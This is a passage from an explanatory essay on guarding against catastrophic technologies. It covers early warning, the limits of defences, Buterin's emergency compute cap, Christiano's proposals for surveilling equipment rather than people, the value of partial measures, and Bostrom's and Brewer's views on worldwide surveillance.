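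Early warning makes other defences more effective. If infections double every three days, an alarm that comes 15 days earlier means 1/32 as many cases when the response begins. Many cities tested their sewage for the Covid-19 virus, which let them monitor thousands of people at once without identifying anyone. Doctors can miss an infection that takes years to make people ill. HIV had been spreading for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981.

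Defences cannot protect against every threat. Air filters in buildings would do little against a mirror bacterium that spread through soil and killed crops. Installing them worldwide would take years, and someone might publish an easy recipe for a pathogen tomorrow. No known technology protects a city from a nearby nuclear explosion, and a missile shield may make a rival more likely to strike first. Bostrom adds that favouring protective technology will not solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage when technology has advanced about as far as it can.

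Buterin came to accept that defence alone might not be enough. In a 2025 follow-up, he suggested that, as a last resort, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two to slow dangerous AI. That would require much more international control than air filters do, so his programme overlaps with Bostrom's global governance in an emergency, though Buterin wanted the control to be narrow and brief.

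### Watching equipment instead of people

In *Surveil things, not people* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that one person's share of the world's resources might become enough to destroy the world easily if people could use it freely. He thought society would have to change significantly to cope with that. Under the change he preferred, a state could closely watch dangerous equipment and materials and leave most people's conversations and homes alone.

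He had already explored a more drastic version in 2016, in which a single agency controlled all the most advanced factories, chip plants and data centres, much as states now control nuclear weapons. Anyone who wanted to escape its control would have to build a rival industry in secret, which would take hundreds of people. Police can already watch groups of that size without monitoring everybody.

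Critics called this a recipe for dictatorship. They asked what would limit an agency with a monopoly on advanced technology, and how anyone could remove it from power. They also pointed out that controls on nuclear technology had not stopped North Korea. Christiano replied that he was describing something people could imagine, not something they should aim for. The idea is more attractive on a small scale. For example, monitoring DNA suppliers puts one important step under supervision without giving anyone a monopoly on technology.

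Keeping track of special equipment helps prevent destruction only as long as causing it requires such equipment, so this would become less useful if small, cheap machines could do the work of a large laboratory.

### What partial protection is worth

Christiano also offered a way to value measures that solve only one problem. He was discussing the control of advanced AI, but the reasoning applies to other dangers. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the world will learn to manage destructive technology before a particular danger arrives, and a 60 per cent chance that it will before the next one. Removing the first danger then raises the chance of success from 20 to 60 per cent. Christiano thought a gain of about this size was realistic, although one critic found it far too hopeful. If the world were making no progress in managing such technology, removing one danger would only postpone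 disaster.

Bostrom accepts that it might be prudent to begin with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. But he cautions that these measures cover only some scenarios, perhaps only temporarily, so they cannot replace a general solution.

Brewer rejects worldwide surveillance as things stand. She thinks it would do harm even if well-meaning people ran it with democratic consent and excellent results, because it would limit free thought, discourage people from being unusual and weaken trust. If it worked badly, it might give everyone a false sense of security. She also objects to relying on any system with a single point of failure.

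Narrower measures also reduce how much a general solution would add. Suppose the risk of a Type-1 disaster over the next fifty years is 10 per cent, narrow measures would cut it to 5, and adding a panopticon would cut it to 2. The panopticon would then reduce the risk by 3 percentage points, not 8, but would still bring all its own dangers. If narrow measures removed only 1 point, the case for the panopticon would be much stronger.
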